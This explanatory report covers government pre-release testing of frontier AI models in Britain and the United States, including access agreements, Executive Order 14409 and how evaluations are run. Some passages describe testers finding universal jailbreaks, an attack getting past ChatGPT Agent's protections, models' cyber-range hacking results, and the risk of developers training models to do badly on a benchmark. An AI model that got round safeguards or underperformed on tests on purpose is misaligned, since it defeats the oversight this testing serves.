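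Testers who want to know whether the safeguards work need the filters switched on and an explanation of how they operate. Anthropic and OpenAI both provided this for a series of tests that the American and British institutes described in 2025. Britain's AI Security Institute says the companies provided "in-depth model access", including tools and details of safeguards that they don't publish. Burges Salmon, a law firm, says they also provided internal documentation. A tester who knows the design can look directly for gaps instead of guessing why a filter stopped a request. Such a test is harder on the safeguards than most real attacks, but a determined attacker may eventually learn the same things by trial and error.

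Classified testing under the 2026 agreements may require a company to run a copy of its model on a government system, because a classified network is normally cut off from the internet and so from the company's servers. NIST doesn't explain how it handles this. If the government does hold a copy, it has to protect the weights from theft. A stolen version without safeguards would be more dangerous than the model on sale.

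#### Secrecy and results

Companies have good reason to want confidentiality, since competitors would like to know what an unreleased model can do and when it will launch, and a description of its safeguards would help anyone trying to defeat them. American companies have some legal protection whatever their agreements contain. The Freedom of Information Act exempts trade secrets from disclosure, and the Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal employees to reveal them without authorisation.

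The testers also have secrets to protect, above all their test questions. OpenMined develops secure computing tools that aim to let two organisations run a calculation together without showing each other their data. With such tools, CAISI could in principle test a model on secret questions without the company reading them or CAISI holding the model.

Several groups may see the test results. In the United States, evaluators from other agencies can join tests run by CAISI, a small office in the Commerce Department. They regularly give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of government experts on AI and national security. The company also gets suggestions. In Britain, ministers use UK AISI's findings to decide whether they need to intervene.

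The public sees much less. The AI Security Institute said after its first year that it can't release all its results because they often contain sensitive material. It also said that its tests are not "government safety certificates" and that it never endorses a model as safe. When a company announces that a government institute tested its model before launch, that doesn't mean the institute judged the model safe, and the institute may have found serious problems that it can't discuss.

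Neither institute can order a company to fix the problems it finds. NIST refers to "voluntary product improvements". A British minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament in April 2026 that UK AISI works with companies to "suggest mitigations", according to *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) on Parallel Parliament, a website that republishes parliamentary records. A company may still have a strong incentive to listen, because fixing a problem before launch is usually easier than dealing with a scandal afterwards.

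#### How either side can leave

Nobody has published the exit terms of the American agreements. Their renegotiation shows that the two sides can change them, and a company could probably withdraw easily if the agreements are as non-binding as Jackson describes. It might not even need to withdraw formally, since it could provide its next model late, or with all its safeguards on, and outsiders would have no way to tell.

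A government can also stop testing, cut its institute's budget or change what it tests for, so companies take a risk too when they plan a launch around a government's schedule.

### How Britain obtained access

Britain's access to unreleased models began with a spoken agreement. According to a TIME article carried by Magzter, Rishi Sunak met the chief executives of three AI companies months before the Bletchley summit. He surprised them by turning from the economy to the risks of AI, and got each to agree to give his government prerelease access to their latest models. Morrison's *Rishi Sunak touts UK AI safety research at London Tech Week* names the companies as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

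Ministers already had promises from three leading developers, which helps explain why they described the Bletchley outcome as an agreement on access. The government didn't publish terms for those promises either, so the parties could later remember them slightly differently.

The differences surfaced within months. In February 2024, China Daily relayed a Financial Times report that the companies wanted UK AISI to speed up its tests. Unnamed sources close to the companies pointed out that the companies had no legal duty to change or delay a product because of the results. Ian Hogarth, who chaired the institute, replied that companies had "agreed that governments should test their models before they are released" and that it was putting this into practice. A government spokesperson said testing was already under way.

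The companies had reason to complain about delays. A few weeks can matter when a rival is about to launch, and UK AISI was still a very new organisation that had to invent many of its methods. A company that agreed to testing in principle had not necessarily agreed to wait as long as it took. The institute could just as reasonably answer that rushed testing would defeat the purpose. An agreement with a fixed testing period might have avoided much of the argument.

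On 17 April 2024, Greg Clark, who chaired the House of Commons committee on science and technology, asked in Parliament whether UK AISI had received access to the new models that developers were about to release, and whether developers had changed anything at its request. According to Parallel Parliament's *Oral Answers to Questions* (2024), Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, replied that the institute was the first in the world to test models both before and after deployment, but wouldn't name any because the information was "highly commercially sensitive". She didn't answer his second question directly, saying only that the government expected "relevant action" where it found risks.

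Politico reported the missing access later that month. *Safety first?*, an analysis by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, cites the case as evidence that voluntary agreements were "fraying".

The government's account was more positive, though the difference may be smaller than it sounds. In May 2024, the AI Security Institute reported that it had tested one frontier model before deployment and seen "real engagement" from the leading companies. Testing one model is consistent with Politico's account that one of the four developers had provided access, and "real engagement" could describe months of talks with the other three. UK AISI and its critics seem to have disagreed more about whether this was good enough, six months after the summit, than about what had happened.

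Clark's committee, the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, addressed the matter in *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2024), published at the end of May. It said the reported difficulties were, "if accurate, a major concern". It argued that testing models already available was worthwhile, but that releasing new models without the promised assessment would undermine UK AISI's mission and public trust. According to Computer Weekly, the committee asked the government to name the models UK AISI had tested before deployment, describe the tests, summarise the findings and disclose any changes developers had made as a result. It also asked which models the institute had been unable to access, and why.

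Labour had won the election that July, so the answer came from a new government. Whittaker's *Governance of AI* summarises the government as saying that UK AISI was working with multiple developers, but that many details were commercially sensitive and couldn't be published. Donelan had given essentially the same answer. The difficulty is that this confidentiality protects companies that share nothing as well as those that share their secrets. The government could perhaps have answered yes or no for each released model without revealing any findings.

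The new government also planned to establish UK AISI by law. That would not by itself give the institute a right of access to unreleased models, because the government described its role as leading "voluntary collaboration". When asked in October 2025 about making pre-deployment testing mandatory, Narayan answered that UK AISI tested models before and after deployment in voluntary collaboration with developers, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

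#### Access since 2024

UK AISI's access seems to have improved. Narayan said in October 2025 that the institute had tested over 30 models, up from the single pre-deployment test of early 2024, although the newer figure includes models tested after release. He gave the same figure in April 2026, but the government probably hadn't updated it, since the institute is unlikely to have tested nothing in between.

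The best evidence is from that same month, when Anthropic announced Mythos but kept it from the public because it could find and exploit flaws in computer systems. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that UK AISI was the only government organisation outside the United States to receive the model for safety testing. UK AISI released findings six days after the announcement. Unless the testers worked extraordinarily fast, Anthropic had probably given them access before the announcement.

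But access has not been consistent. *60 U.K. lawmakers accuse Google of breaking AI safety pledge* reports that Google DeepMind didn't give the institute access to Gemini 2.5 Pro before deploying it in 2025.

### What the published memoranda promise

In 2025 the British government signed memoranda with three of the leading developers and, unlike the American government, published them in full: the *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025), the *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025) and the *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* (2025). Anthropic has also signed memoranda with Japan and Australia. The table compares the five memoranda on testing, using an official summary for the one with Japan.

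| Parties | Date | Wording on models and testing | Duration | Legal status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK and Anthropic | February 2025 | Continued research on capabilities and security risks | No end date | Voluntary, not legally binding |
| UK and OpenAI | July 2025 | Work on capabilities and risks, which "may include" a new programme for sharing technical information | No end date | Voluntary, not legally binding |
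| Japan's AI Safety Institute and Anthropic | October 2025 | Exchange of information and best practices on evaluation methods | Not in the summary | Not in the summary |
| UK and Google DeepMind | December 2025 | "Priority technical access" to frontier models for UK AISI | 36 months | Voluntary, not legally binding |
| Australia and Anthropic | April 2026 | Technical exchanges on capabilities and risks | No end date | Not intended to have legal effect |

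Only Google DeepMind promises access to models, and its promise is vague. The memorandum doesn't define "technical access", specify who UK AISI has priority over, or mention unreleased models. Google DeepMind could therefore give the institute a model on launch day, ahead of other outside researchers, and plausibly claim to have kept its promise.

The memoranda with Anthropic and OpenAI contain no promise of access, yet Anthropic gave UK AISI access to Mythos, and both companies gave it unpublished details of their safeguards. In practice, the testing must therefore rely on other written terms, which are not public, or on informal arrangements with each company. The AI Security Institute's *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind* describes a research memorandum that builds on two years of working together, including on frontier model testing, so that testing was already happening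 before either of the December 2025 documents.

The research memorandum covers sharing data and ideas, joint publications and several shared projects. One project studies how to monitor a model's chain of thought, the written reasoning that some models produce before they answer. Another, according to Google DeepMind (2025), studies models that follow instructions correctly but still behave in ways that are bad for people's wellbeing. This is useful safety research, but a company can take part in all of it without giving the government access to an unreleased model.

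The three British memoranda are mainly about economic opportunities, as their titles suggest. OpenAI will explore taking part in the government's AI Growth Zones. Google DeepMind will explore a version of its Gemini model for government departments and try to develop another based on England's national curriculum. Testing takes up about a paragraph in each memorandum. All three state that they don't affect future government purchasing. Even so, the department responsible for UK AISI is also trying to attract investment from the companies that the institute tests, which gives the department some reason to limit its complaints if a company provides a model late or not at all.

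None of the three documents has a clause on trade secrets, who may see test results or how much notice a party must give before leaving. The Google DeepMind text covers personal data but not confidential information about models. The omissions make sense if the documents are statements of goodwill, and a party doesn't need an exit clause to leave a non-binding document. But they don't explain how British access works.

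Likewise, nothing in the Japanese or Australian documents gives either government the access Britain had to Mythos. The memorandum of cooperation between the Japan AI Safety Institute and Anthropic, as summarised in the institute's notice *米Anthropic社とMOCを締結しました。* (2025), covers methods that companies use to evaluate their own models and aims to support tools and benchmarks that work across countries. The Australian Government (2026) memorandum provides for exchanges with Australia's AI Safety Institute and has sections on data centres, energy and skills. It also allows the parties to make separate arrangements for specific areas, so access could follow later.

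Microsoft's agreement with UK AISI, which it announced together with its CAISI agreement in May 2026, looks closer to a testing arrangement. Microsoft says the two will research ways to evaluate high-risk capabilities and the safeguards against them, and will study how chatbots deal with users in sensitive situations. Microsoft has not published the agreement's text.

### Testing a model without an agreement

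A government doesn't need an agreement to test an open-weight model. Its scientists can download the model and run it on their own machines, possibly without the developer knowing. In September 2025, CAISI published an evaluation of three models it had tested this way, all from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. One of them, R1, had been available since January. CAISI didn't have to negotiate a memorandum with DeepSeek, which would have been politically difficult for both sides.

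In some respects, testers have more freedom with an open-weight model than under an access agreement. They can remove the model's safeguards by training it further, examine its inner workings and repeat a test as often as they like. The developer can't see their questions or withdraw access if it dislikes the results. The testers also owe the developer no confidentiality, so they can publish what they find, subject to their own security rules.

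The main disadvantage is that such a test comes too late to change the release, though businesses may still learn from it that a model is insecure. Testers may also lack the developer's internal documents. The model they download may behave differently from the version on the developer's website, where the company can add filters or change the model at any time.

Once a company has released a closed model (one whose weights it keeps private), a government can also test it without a special agreement, by using it as any customer would. In April 2024, during the dispute over access, UK AISI tested publicly available language models for cyber abilities, knowledge of chemistry and biology, autonomy and the strength of their safeguards. It reported that even basic jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's refusals) worked on them. The institute could learn a good deal this way, but only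 about models the public was already using.

A government needs the developer's cooperation to test a model before release, whether the model is closed or open-weight. After release, it can always test an open-weight model without that cooperation. An American or European company that plans to publish a model's weights would arguably be a better candidate for an access agreement than one that keeps them private, because it can't withdraw the model once the weights are public.

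### Developers with no known agreement

Meta and Amazon are the most prominent American developers missing from CAISI's announcements of August 2024 and May 2026. Nvidia, which develops models as well as chips, is missing too. Companies can also offer a model for testing under Executive Order 14409, so a developer without a CAISI agreement may still give the American government access to its models.

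Meta, Amazon and xAI have no published memorandum with the British government on access to their models, though xAI has an agreement with CAISI. France's Mistral AI, Canada's Cohere, and China's DeepSeek and Z.ai have no known agreement with either institute. Any government can still test the open-weight models from DeepSeek and Z.ai.

Some of these companies, such as Meta, may have shared models with a government without announcing it. British ministers have refused to name the models that UK AISI tests, and the institute worked with Google DeepMind for about two years before the memorandum of December 2025.

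## The 2026 American testing framework and the office that tests

Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026 gives American developers a second way to have the government test an unreleased model, alongside their agreements with CAISI. It gives the leading role to the National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency in the defence department that intercepts foreign communications and protects classified American networks. The order doesn't mention CAISI, and the agencies in charge only have to consult CAISI's parent agency, NIST.

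### How the order works

Section 3 of the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), covers testing. It first gave the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian networks, 60 days to develop a classified process for benchmarking the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models. Because the benchmark measures only cyber capabilities, the order would not cover a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking, although CAISI might still test it.

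The same agencies set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The order doesn't define the term, as the Congressional Research Service points out, so a developer can't tell from the public text whether a new model will qualify.

The NSA's director decides which models are covered. The director has to consult several other officials but doesn't need their agreement. They include the head of CISA and the national cyber director, who advises the president on cybersecurity. *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Ropes & Gray, notes that this leaves the final decision to an intelligence agency rather than a civilian body such as NIST.

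A developer can ask the government whether a model still in development is covered. If it is, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days, under rules on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk and intellectual property. A developer that offered only two days would still comply with the order. The Congressional Research Service warns that a review may be too short to find the risks, that major developers may refuse to take part and that narrow criteria may leave dangerous models out. It adds that collecting sensitive details about models in federal systems could attract hackers.

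#### When the 30 days end

In the order, the 30 days end on the date when the developer plans to release the model to "other trusted partners", which may be much earlier than the public release. Much of the press coverage instead describes the government's testing period as running up to public release, including *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) and *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (CBS News, 2026).

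Suppose a company plans to give a model to a group of banks on 1 October and to the public on 1 November. Under the order, the government could have the model from 1 September. Under the version reported in the press, it would have to wait until 2 October, a day after the banks received it. By then, any of the banks could have misused the model or let someone else gain access to it.

The order doesn't separately address a company that releases a model to the public without releasing it to partners first. In that case, the deadline would presumably be the public launch.

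#### Trusted partners

The developer and the government together choose the trusted partners, who get a head start over attackers to fix their own systems. Another part of the order mentions rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as critical infrastructure operators that need better tools, including covered models where appropriate.

The order contains no criteria for choosing partners. A bank that gets a model a month before its competitors has a commercial advantage as well as better security, so companies left off the list have reason to ask how the government drew it up. They can't use the order to challenge the choice in court, because section 5(c) rules out any enforceable rights. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) puts the number of organisations with early access at roughly 100. De Mooy, an AI policy consultant, worries that researchers,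 smaller firms and civil society groups will never have the standing to negotiate a place.

#### How voluntary the process is

Under section 3(c), nothing in section 3 authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". So even if the NSA's director decides that a model is covered, the developer may release it the next day without showing it to anyone.

But section 3(c) limits only section 3. The government keeps its powers under other laws, and it used one of them within weeks of the order. Forlini reports that in June it put Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 under export controls, which effectively took both models off the market, and then worked with Anthropic on security before the models became available again. De Mooy says the shutdown lasted nineteen days. She also describes a two-week restricted rollout of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, and suspects that the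 companies complied because resisting would have hurt them more.

These episodes came before the framework was ready, so they don't show how it works, but they do give a developer a fairly strong reason to volunteer its next model. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) calls the result a "de facto" licensing system. That seems a little strong, because a company can legally refuse, but the threat of another shutdown could make refusal rare.

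### From the draft to an unpublished framework

Trump was due to sign the order in May, but the White House scrapped the signing. NHPR's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) reports that Trump worried the order would stifle American companies competing with China. The earlier version gave the government up to 90 days with a model, and the final one cut this to 30.

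The administration was divided over model testing. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a reprinted Wall Street Journal report, describes the order as a win for the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, and the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, who wanted testing to give more weight to security. The venture capitalist David Sacks, who advised the White House on AI, warned that overzealous testing could slow companies down. The shorter period may have been a concession to get the order signed.

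The 60 days ran out on 1 August. Two days later, a White House official said the agencies had met the deadline, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. On 4 August, White House staff went through the framework with a larger group that included Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and some smaller companies. Forlini, whose sources described the text at the meeting as a draft, was unsure whether it was final.

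The participants also discussed open-source models, though Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) does not report what they said. These models fit the order's design badly, because trusted partners keep their head start only while attackers do not have the model.

#### What is secret and what is merely unpublished

Three sources told Axios that the White House didn't plan to publish the framework and would give the details only to companies in the process. Some of this secrecy comes from the order and some doesn't:

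| Part of the process | Status |
|---|---|
| Benchmark of cyber capabilities | Classified under the order |
| Threshold for a covered model | Classified, according to Axios; agencies may tell developers and researchers "as appropriate" |
| Framework for access and confidentiality | Not classified, but available only to participating companies |
| Criteria for trusted partners | None published |

The order doesn't require the White House to publish the framework. A White House official told Axios that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, called the decision not to publish "baffling" and objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. His objection is strong as it applies to the framework, because rules about confidentiality and access periods reveal very little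 about how to attack a network, and a company that hasn't joined needs to see them to decide whether it should.

#### Disclosure since September

CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported on 10 September that the framework's text was unpublished. It was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner listed some open questions, such as which models the framework covers and whether it prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

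It is almost as unclear which companies are taking part. AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook* names Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia among the participants. All six either commented on the draft or came to the August meeting, but that doesn't show that they have submitted models under the framework. Google said on 21 July, before the framework was complete, that it had given the government its 3.5 Flash Cyber model ahead of release.

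The best public evidence of what happened afterwards comes from the American request, reportedly dropped in October, that developers withhold new models from UK AISI. In September, Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* relayed a Politico report that the national cyber director's office had asked developers to wait until the American government had tested the models. An unnamed official called this "our policy with every new frontier model". Anthropic didn't give Mythos 5.1 to UK AISI, but the institute tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

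The official's remark suggests that the government expected to test all the most capable American models, but it doesn't make clear which agency did the testing or whether the developers provided the models under the framework. The remark also helps explain why foreign governments want to see the text. Axios couldn't establish whether any of those governments would qualify as trusted partners.

### Who checks the NSA's decisions

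The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises the order for letting the NSA's director set the standard and then judge models against it. If the benchmark is flawed, outside experts have no way to notice. A badly designed test could let a dangerous model escape review or put a harmless one on the covered list.

Under the order, the Treasury and CISA share responsibility with the NSA for the benchmark and the threshold. But the NSA probably has the most expertise in offensive hacking, so the other two may well defer to it. All three are also part of the same administration, so none is an outside check.

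As a remedy, the federation proposes using federally funded research and development centres, which are outside organisations that do research for a government sponsor. Its examples include MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. These centres would assess the standards used to evaluate models, and government agencies would still make the final decision. The federal government already approves cloud computing services in a similar way.

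The proposal adds a step to a process that has at most 30 days for each model. The federation considers this manageable because the centres already have secure buildings, technical staff and defence contracts. The centres don't depend on AI companies for money, so they would have little reason to be lenient with a developer. But their contracts make them dependent on the defence department, which includes the NSA, and this is the plan's weakness. They might be good at catching technical mistakes but less willing to challenge a decision the department cared about.

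The federation wants NIST to publish eligibility criteria for trusted partners after consulting the NSA and CISA. This would be easier to do, since criteria for hospitals or power companies needn't contain anything classified.

#### The case for secrecy

The White House hasn't explained its secrecy in detail, but there is a good argument for part of it. A published benchmark could show hostile governments which attacks American models can carry out and which officials fear most. Developers could also train their models to do well or badly on the test. De Mooy, who is critical of the process, accepts that officials should classify some technical details and that it is reasonable to review models with advanced cyber capabilities before release.

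She points to export controls as a precedent. For decades, the American government published technical limits, such as the length of an encryption key in bits, while keeping its assessment methods classified. A company could look up the limit and know whether the rules applied to its product.

Such a number is harder to find for AI. The usual candidate is training compute, the amount of calculation used to produce a model. The 2023 order that Trump revoked used a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. De Mooy points out that companies can stay just below such a limit, that better algorithms get more out of the same compute, and that further training can make a model more capable at little cost. She would therefore use a public number only to decide which models to test for dangerous capabilities.

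Her other proposals concern procedure, where the argument for secrecy is weaker:

- If the review period runs out, the developer can release the model unless the government invokes a specific legal power to stop it.
- The developer gets written reasons for a decision and can appeal to another authority.
- The government publishes yearly figures on how many models it reviewed, how long the reviews took and how they ended.

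So few companies make models this capable that outsiders could probably guess from the yearly figures which ones had run into trouble. The figures would still contain nothing about how to carry out an attack. De Mooy also thinks that reviewing one model at a time misses risks from groups of AI agents that share information and tools. A single model's benchmark score might not show what hundreds of copies could do together.

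### The condition of CAISI

While the NSA's role was growing, CAISI, which had been testing models since 2024, was losing staff and influence. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the budget of its British counterpart, UK AISI, according to AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House*, published in November 2026. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, from July, puts UK AISI's funding at almost six times CAISI's and its staff at more than three times CAISI's. The two estimates may cover different budget years. By either estimate, the United States spends far less on testing than Britain does, even though it has most of the leading developers.

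CAISI lost two directors in 2026. Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, took over in April, and the White House removed him four days later. Some officials attributed this to the administration's feud with Anthropic, according to the Wall Street Journal report in the Hindustan Times. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. A department official said Fall's appointment had been temporary from the start (Bennet 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). The department expected to name a permanent director within weeks, but in November the head of NIST, Arvind Raman, was still filling in.

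These troubles don't seem to come from a lack of expertise. Transformer describes CAISI's technical staff as among the strongest in Washington, and the office's head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, previously led OpenAI's work on aligning its models. OpenAI asked the administration to give the office more money and responsibility. OpenAI may prefer testers it already knows to an intelligence agency, but it would have little reason to lobby for an office that did poor work.

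#### The halt in public reports

CAISI used to publish some of its assessments of AI models. Accounts appear to differ on whether it stopped in June or August, but the evidence for June is much better. The Wall Street Journal reported that Cairncross and other officials had told CAISI to halt publication while the government carried out the order that Trump had signed "last week", which places the report in the second week of June. Hsiao (2026) summarised the same report on 10 June in *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*. Transformer also dates the halt to June.

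The August date comes from the AP story and refers to when Congress "started asking" why the reports had stopped. A quick reader could easily mistake it for the date of the halt.

The instruction was supposed to last while the government implemented the order. The framework was complete by early August, but AP found in November that CAISI had not resumed publication. Some results from its partnerships have come out. After the office took its newest name, Scale AI itself published the chemistry benchmark it had developed with the office.

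CAISI kept testing models out of public view. It had lost some of its public role before the order, when the White House had it take down the announcement of its agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI in May. Some officials complained to the Journal that the order gave a new group work CAISI was already doing.

#### Influence without independence

CAISI's recent tests have had little visible effect. It appears to have tested Anthropic's models only days before the June export controls, and Transformer reports that the results had little influence on the decision, which was shaped by people close to the president. The safety reports from Anthropic (on Mythos and Fable) and OpenAI (on GPT-5.6) list several weaknesses found by UK AISI but none found by CAISI. That may be because CAISI has fewer resources, although it could have given the companies findings that they weren't free to publish.

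The request that CAISI staff report informally to a White House office could make this better or worse. The hope that it will bring influence and money has some basis, since an office that the president's advisers ignore can't do much with its findings. UK AISI also has close political connections, which Transformer considers part of its strength. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI.

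The British institute, however, can still publish some of its results, so outsiders can compare them with what ministers say. CAISI is moving closer to the White House while publishing almost nothing, so if someone softened a finding, the public would probably never know. The arrangement is also informal, so Congress would struggle to find out who asked for what.

The Commerce Department weakened its scientific integrity policy on 19 August. The changes, which a September letter from the Senate Banking Committee (2026) criticises, removed a ban on political interference and commitments to protect data from suppression, delay or alteration. An October letter from Senator Wyden's office (2026) names NIST among the bodies whose data the public needs to trust. The senators were mainly concerned with census and economic figures, but the policy applies across the department, so a CAISI scientist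 who objected to an altered report would now have less to rely on. The change can't have caused CAISI's reports to stop, because they had stopped two months earlier.

Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute, told AP that the administration is treating model safety as a national security matter that calls for secrecy. He worries that this pushes aside consumer protection, privacy and civil rights, none of which the classified cyber benchmark covers. Among other evidence, he cites the fact that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads the Super Intelligence Force, a task force that Trump set up on 4 October.

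The task force has 120 days to recommend how the government should oversee AI, so its report is due around 1 February 2027. Clayton wants the public to see the government as "the cop on the beat", according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026), and the task force is considering whether to make companies report incidents. Mandatory reporting would tell officials about failures that pre-release tests missed, but it wouldn't give CAISI or the NSA a right to examine a model before release.

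## How a government test of a model is carried out

When a developer lets a government test an unreleased model, the test usually has seven steps. Government testers control most of the technical steps in the middle. The company largely decides which version they get, how long they can test it and whether to release the model afterwards.

| Step | What happens | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the risks | Testers pick the dangers to look for, such as cyberattacks | Government |
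| Receiving the model | The company provides a version of the model for a limited time | Mostly the company |
| Building tasks | Testers write questions and simulated targets, or borrow public ones | Government |
| Elicitation | Testers try to get the model's best performance | Government, with whatever access the company gives |
| Scoring | Testers count successes and read records of what the model did | Government |
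| Reporting | Testers send their findings to the company | Government, within the limits of confidentiality |
| Release | The company launches, changes, delays or cancels the model | Company |

A bad test result doesn't by itself block a model's release in Britain or the United States. A government can still influence the release by other means, as the US government did with export controls in June 2026.

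### Two tests from 2024

CAISI and UK AISI published long accounts of two joint tests in late 2024. One covered an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released on 22 October, and the other OpenAI's o1, released on 5 December.

US AISI and UK AISI (2024), as the two offices were then called, tested Claude in four areas: biology, cyberattacks, software and AI development, and the strength of the model's safeguards. Their report on o1 (2024) leaves out safeguards. OpenAI had provided an early version that did not have all the protections planned for the public one, so testing its safeguards would probably have revealed little about the finished product.

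Both reports describe the testers' time with the model as "a limited period of access". The testers first ran a small set of practice tasks and read the results by hand, looking for problems that limited the model's performance. They fixed those problems and then ran the full set. They had to do this twice with o1 because the early version had trouble using software tools and formatting its answers. They wrote workarounds but warned that a version better at using tools might score higher.

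This tuning is part of elicitation, which means trying to get a model's best performance. A tester who skips it may conclude that a model can't do something it could do with a clearer prompt. Much of the work goes into the software that turns a model into an agent. The software sends the model a description of the task, a list of tools and a record of its actions so far. The model proposes an action, the software carries it out in a sandbox and sends back the result, and the cycle repeats until the model solves the task or runs out of turns.

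#### How the testers scored the models

CAISI tested o1's hacking skills on Cybench, a public set of 40 "capture the flag" challenges that Stanford researchers collected from professional-level competitions. In each challenge, the contestant has to break into a system and find a hidden piece of text, the flag, which a computer can check. Some challenges took the fastest human team less than ten minutes, and others took many hours.

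Each model tried each challenge ten times, with up to 100 messages per attempt. o1 succeeded in 35% of attempts. It solved 45% of the challenges at least once in ten tries, a measure called Pass@10. An attacker can often tell whether an attack has worked and try again if it hasn't, so Pass@10 is usually closer to the real risk.

The best of the other models CAISI ran for comparison had a Pass@10 of 35%, which means it solved 14 of the 40 challenges, while o1 solved 18. The reports express uncertainty as a standard error, which is roughly the spread of the scores divided by the square root of the number of tasks. For o1's score of 45%, the standard error is about eight percentage points, so a lead of four challenges is suggestive but not conclusive.

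UK AISI gave o1 a different set of 47 challenges, including 32 that weren't public. On tasks that needed some technical knowledge but no security expertise, o1 solved 79% within ten attempts (Pass@10), against 90% for the best comparison model. On "apprentice" tasks, both scored 46%. o1 led on the American test but not on this one, which shows how much a model's ranking depends on the choice of tasks.

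Claude's biology results depended just as much on its tools. CAISI used part of LAB-Bench, a public set of multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory research. Without tools, Claude scored well below human experts in every category tested except reading tables from research papers. With tools, it beat the experts on questions about DNA and protein sequences. UK AISI also tested Claude on biology but didn't publish its findings.

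To supplement the scores, specialists from CAISI, the NSA and CISA read transcripts of o1's attempts and assessed how realistic the challenges were and where the model was strong or weak.

#### From findings to release

In both cases, the offices shared their initial findings with the company before release. They published their findings four weeks after the launch of Claude and 13 days after the launch of o1. OpenAI's *o1 System Card* (2024), the safety report released with the model, mentions the government tests but says they are "not included in this report".

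Neither joint report recommends for or against release, and both disclaim any judgement on whether the model is safe. The company therefore decides on release without a government verdict.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, for example, reports that the company's own investigation in 2026 found that GPT-6 Astra met the "critical" threshold for hacking ability. OpenAI had written that threshold, judged the model against it and decided which safeguards would be enough.

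### A test that changed a product

Developers sometimes act on what government testers find. In September 2025, OpenAI said CAISI had early access to ChatGPT Agent, a product that can use websites and software on a person's behalf, and then tested the released system. CAISI found two previously unknown security flaws. In a demonstration, an attack that combined them with other weaknesses got past the product's protections about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day, according to BrainAI Pro's *OpenAI partners with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), a summary of OpenAI's account.

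This is a good result for voluntary testing, though it came partly from testing a product that customers were already using. The problem was also fairly easy to deal with, because a company can fix a security hole without giving up anything it wants to sell. A finding that a model is too good at hacking would put the launch itself in question.

UK AISI tested safeguards against biological misuse with OpenAI and worked with Anthropic on the security of its models. Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body* reports that the time UK AISI needed to find a universal jailbreak, one that works on many kinds of forbidden request, rose from minutes to several hours over a few generations of models. Government testing may have contributed, but companies were also improving their safeguards for their own reasons. UK AISI could still get past the safeguards of every system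 it tested. In February 2026 it introduced an automated method for finding universal jailbreaks in even the best-defended systems, according to UK AISI's *Blog*.

### Simulated network attacks in 2026

A capture-the-flag challenge tests one skill at a time, but a real attacker has to combine many. UK AISI therefore builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model has to get through. The best known, "The Last Ones", simulates a 32-step attack on a company with about 20 computers. The institute estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to finish it.

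In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the range, in 3 of its 10 attempts. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 followed, completing the range in 2 of 10 attempts, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

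A newer version of Mythos Preview then completed the range in 6 of 10 attempts (Shah 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). It also completed "Cooling Tower", a simulated industrial control system, in 3 of 10. The table also includes the December results on Zero Energy, the institute's hardest range.

| Results published | Model | Range | Completed attempts |
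|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| Spring 2026 | GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 2 of 10 |
| May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
| December 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 (a twelfth was cut short) |
| December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

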